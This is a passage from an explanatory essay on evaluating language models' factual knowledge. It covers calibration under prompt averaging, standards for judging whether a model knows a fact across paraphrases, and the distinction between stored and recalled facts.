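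Averaging confidence over the five templates cut the error from 0.114 to 0.034 for Qwen3.5-9B, a recent model with nine billion parameters, and from 0.454 to 0.218 for BERT-base, which remained badly overconfident. Kissling and colleagues also tried the margin, which is the probability of the best answer minus that of the second best and needs only one template. The table gives results for four of the older models.

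| Calibration error | One template | Margin, one template | Average, five templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.218 |
| GPT-2 | 0.295 | 0.157 | 0.100 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 |

This average is stricter than the one in the 2023 study. A template whose top answer is different contributes zero, even if it gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.4. The rule for choosing the answer is also peculiar, because it picks the one with the lowest confidence. Suppose four templates produce Iran with a confidence of 0.9 each, and the fifth produces Afghanistan with 0.4. The rule picks Afghanistan and gives it a confidence of 0.4 divided by five, or 0.08. Few people would want to use such an answer, but its low confidence is usually appropriate, which improves the calibration score.

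BERT-base's error fell only to 0.298 under the more natural rule of choosing the most frequent answer. Gemma-7B's rose from 0.077 to 0.081, even though the scoring counted cases without enough agreement as having no error. The increase is tiny, but in the direction one would expect for a model that was already fairly well calibrated.

Counting how many templates agreed was a poor way to measure confidence. Kissling and colleagues judged it by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a model that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. Under the lowest-confidence rule, counting scored 0.338 for BERT-base and 0.191 for OPT-6.7B, while averaging scored 0.205 and 0.110. Counting had also failed as a way of choosing answers for the T5 models. It gives a wrong answer full confidence if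 all five templates produce it, however low the model's confidence was each time.

The largest models in this test were among the best calibrated, whereas the two largest T5 models had been the most overconfident. Kissling and colleagues suspect that larger models are better calibrated mainly because they are right more often, which brings their accuracy closer to their already high confidence. T5-11B was large for its time but got only about 30% of the facts right, so it benefited little from this effect.

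For Llama-3.1-8B, the margin had a lower calibration error than the average, 0.040 against 0.048. The margin is never higher than the probability of the best answer, so it also reduces overconfidence, without any rewording. For GPT-2, using all five templates raised the number of token probabilities to compute from 2.6 million to 13.2 million. Much of the improvement in calibration error can evidently be achieved with less computation.

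Another option that needs little computation is temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by an amount fitted on questions with known answers. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which single prompts with temperature scaling could have a lower calibration error than an unadjusted average over many prompts. However, temperature scaling doesn't change which answer has the highest probability for a given prompt, and it requires known answers, which TTA was meant to do without.

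## What agreement across wordings says about knowledge

Confidence is a matter of degree, but a tester often wants a yes or a no. Does the model know where Gadamer is buried? Thirty answers can support either verdict, depending on the standard. The tester could ask for the right answer to one chosen wording, to at least one wording, or to every wording. Or the tester could combine the answers, as Kamoda and colleagues did, and check only the result. Two facts from their study show how the verdicts differ:

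| Standard | Gadamer's burial place | Para District's continent |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | Yes | No |
| Right on at least one wording | Yes | Yes |
| Right on every wording | No | No |
| Right after combining | No | Yes |

A model that answers every wording correctly meets all four standards. But because the study adds up probabilities across wordings, the combined answer can be right even if the right answer never came first for any single wording. Suppose the right answer is Heidelberg. One wording gives Bonn 0.5 and Heidelberg 0.4, and another gives Erlangen 0.5 and Heidelberg 0.4. Heidelberg has the highest total, 0.8, although the model's top answer was wrong both times.

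### Lucky guesses and broken questions

"At least one" is too generous when few answers are possible. A model that picks one of the seven continents at random is wrong six times out of seven, so over thirty independent tries:

P(right at least once) = 1 − (6/7)³⁰ ≈ 0.99

Such a model would pass about 495 of the study's 500 continent questions by guessing alone. A vote among its thirty guesses would be right only one time in seven, the same as a single guess.

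A model's answers to different wordings of a question are not independent. A model that answers "Africa" to all 30 wordings has in effect guessed once, so the real figure would be lower. The chance of guessing correctly at least once also falls as the number of possible answers grows. In 30 independent guesses, it is 26% with 100 equally likely answers and 3% with 1,000. But models seldom give every possible answer equal probability. A French-sounding name makes "French" a good guess for someone's native language, and the study's relations also include religion, sport and country of citizenship, where an informed guess is often correct.

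Requiring a correct answer every time rules out nearly all lucky guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of guessing a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten at one in ten million. But automatic rewording can make this standard impossible to meet, because it sometimes garbles the question. Even a model that knows a lot about Gadamer should not answer "Heidelberg" to the garbled versions of the question about him.

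Even with thirty good wordings, requiring a correct answer to every one would be a hard test. A model with a 98% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, would get all thirty right for only 55% of facts. Each added wording makes it harder to get all of them right and easier to get at least one right, so a score based on nine wordings is not comparable with one based on thirty.

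Combining answers across wordings can work even when some of the questions are broken, but it can also lose a correct answer that the model gave to the original question. T5-11B lost about 460 correct answers this way. A tester who looked only at the combined answers would record those facts as unknown, even though the model had answered a clear question correctly. Some of the 460 may have been lucky guesses, and the combined answers don't show which.

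The share of problems a model gets right at least once can be much larger than the share it gets right by voting. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small Llama model tried each of 500 maths problems 256 times, with no rewording. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. The accuracy of the vote had almost stopped improving by about 64 attempts.

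### Between a quarter and a half of the questions

Faghih and colleagues applied all four standards to 13 models, using two collections of factual questions and two of maths problems. They prepared the rewordings much more carefully than in the 2023 study. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases, and a filter dropped any that shared too many words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second program checked that the two questions implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the collection. The models ran without random sampling, so a changed answer was due to the changed wording.

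The table shows the results on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions.

| Right answers on SimpleQA (%) | Original wording | At least one paraphrase | Every paraphrase | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 31.0 | 7.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 22.5 | 8.4 | 15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 6.8 |

GPT-4.1 "knows" a quarter or half of the answers, depending on the standard. The vote left its accuracy almost unchanged because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The published rates imply that, out of 1,040 questions, the vote turned about 45 of its right answers into failures and about 46 failures into right answers. GPT-4o lost about 66 right answers and gained about 30.

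Faghih and colleagues labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and then took the most common label. This pools all the different wrong answers, whereas a user would vote among the answers themselves. Suppose the correct answer is "Heidelberg", and ten wordings produce it four times, "Erlangen" three times and "Bonn" three times. "Heidelberg" wins a vote among the answers, but "incorrect" wins a vote among the labels by six to four. The majority-vote column may therefore understate what combining the answers would achieve.

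GPT-4o's share of wrong answers also fell, from 24.4% to 18.1%, while the share of questions labeled "not attempted" rose from 55.8% to 65.6%. Among the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose slightly, from about 45% to 47%. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge was a greater tendency to decline to answer, which is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

Faghih and colleagues treat "at least one" as a rough upper limit on what a model knows. They argue that chance can't explain a right answer to an open question, since thousands of cities could be the capital of France. The argument is stronger for SimpleQA than for questions about continents, but it assumes that the model can't narrow the options. If a model can place an event only within a ten-year span, nine independent guesses will include the right year about 61% of the time.

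They also tried to recover the extra knowledge by having a model write several paraphrases of each question and then give one answer based on all of them. Six of the seven models they tested this way got more questions right. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8%. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. Guessing more often would produce the same pattern, so the GPT-3.5 result is poor evidence of recovered knowledge.

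### A different answer or a different format

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. One scoring method compared the probabilities of the answer options. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. They saw a similar reduction with two older models, so the effect is not confined to recent ones.

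This objection applies to two steps of the 2023 study, because Kamoda and colleagues required identical text both to add up an answer's probabilities and to score the result. For some of the facts that T5-11B lost, the model may therefore have given the right answer in a new format. They did not grade any answers by meaning, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can't explain their two printed examples, though, because Africa and South America are different continents, and Erlangen and Heidelberg are different cities.

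Faghih and colleagues avoided the problem by having four language models grade each factual answer on its meaning. They accepted a label only if at least three of the four agreed, including both OpenAI models. Many answers still switched between right and wrong when the wording changed.

The evidence from Hua and colleagues is also less relevant to factual probing than it first appears, because on SimpleQA they changed only the instruction before the question, not the question itself. One such instruction was "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question." Three students graded GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 of the questions, and for 88% of those questions the verdict was the same under all 12 templates. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 73%.

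Faghih and colleagues reported almost identical figures for the same model on the same benchmark, even though they did reword the questions. For 86% of the questions, GPT-4.1-mini got either every paraphrase right or every paraphrase wrong, but most of these were questions it always got wrong. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one wording, it answered only 37% correctly in every wording. The 86% is reassuring about the stability of a benchmark score, but the 37% is more informative about whether the model has a particular fact.

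Overall accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change. GPT-4.1, for example, had 45 losses and 46 gains. Hua and colleagues mainly measured how much overall accuracy varied, so their main result and that of Faghih and colleagues can both be true.

### Facts a model stores but cannot recall

None of the four standards helps much with a question that a model always gets wrong. The model may not have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to recall it. Kamoda and colleagues set out to reduce this ambiguity in their 2023 study. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) address it by testing separately whether a model has stored a fact. Most of them work at Google Research, and Google's models are among the 13 they tested.

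They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model had stored this fact, they gave it the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off after "along with bassist", and had it continue the text. A second version of the test gave the same context but ended with a direct question. The idea is that a model trained on this text should be able to reproduce the fact when given the words that lead up to it.

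To test whether the model knew the fact, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist in different wordings, and two asked in reverse which band Paterson had formed with three former members of Friends Again. The model answered each prompt eight times, and another language model graded the answers. A prompt counted as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right. In symbols, where g(q) is the share of right answers to prompt q:

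- The model **stores** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two prompts with context.
- The model **knows** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without context.

Calderon and colleagues tested knowledge both with and without extended reasoning, the intermediate text that a model can write before its answer. They always tested storage without it, so that the model could not work the fact out from other facts.

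| Share of facts (%) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, known without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Stored, known only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Stored, not known either way | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not stored, but known with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not stored and not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

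GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but did not know directly, and at most 20% of those it had not stored. This difference is a good sign that the storage test measures something real.

Models failed to recall stored facts more often when the facts were obscure or the question was reversed. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but its recall of the stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the article's direction and 74% in reverse. Yet models could often recognise an answer that they couldn't produce. When they could choose from four options, they did about as well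 on reverse questions as on forward ones, or better.

Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and more natural ones. These comparisons used overall pass rates, in which gains and losses on individual facts can cancel out, so the apparent conflict with Faghih and colleagues may not be real.

Averaging over wordings cannot separate storage from recall in this way. If all thirty answers are wrong, the tester still doesn't know whether the model lacks the fact or fails to recall it. Rewordings of "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" also all go from the person to the place, and none supplies the text in which the model may have learned the answer. The distinction matters because a better question can help only if the model has stored the fact. Gemma 3 1B had apparently not stored 85% of the facts, so a better question usually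 couldn't help. Calderon and colleagues did not test the T5 models, which may well be closer to the small Gemma models than to GPT-5.

Calderon and colleagues' definitions also rest on assumptions. A passage of about 100 words might help a model guess the answer rather than remember it. They tried to choose facts that the context doesn't give away, and Gemma 3 1B passed the storage test for only 14% of them, but a stronger model may use hints better. The facts come only from Wikipedia, which models probably see more of in training than most sources. The definition of knowledge also requires a model to recall a fact in both directions, so a model that can name the bassist but not the band counts as not knowing the fact.

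One definition is also stricter than the other, which creates a gap by itself. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each prompt, with or without context. It passes at least one of two prompts 99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time, so it would appear to store nearly every fact and fail to recall about a third of them. These figures are close to GPT-5's. Chance alone would not make rare facts so much harder to recall than popular ones, or reverse questions harder than forward ones, so the recall problem is probably real, but its measured size depends heavily on how many questions a model must pass.
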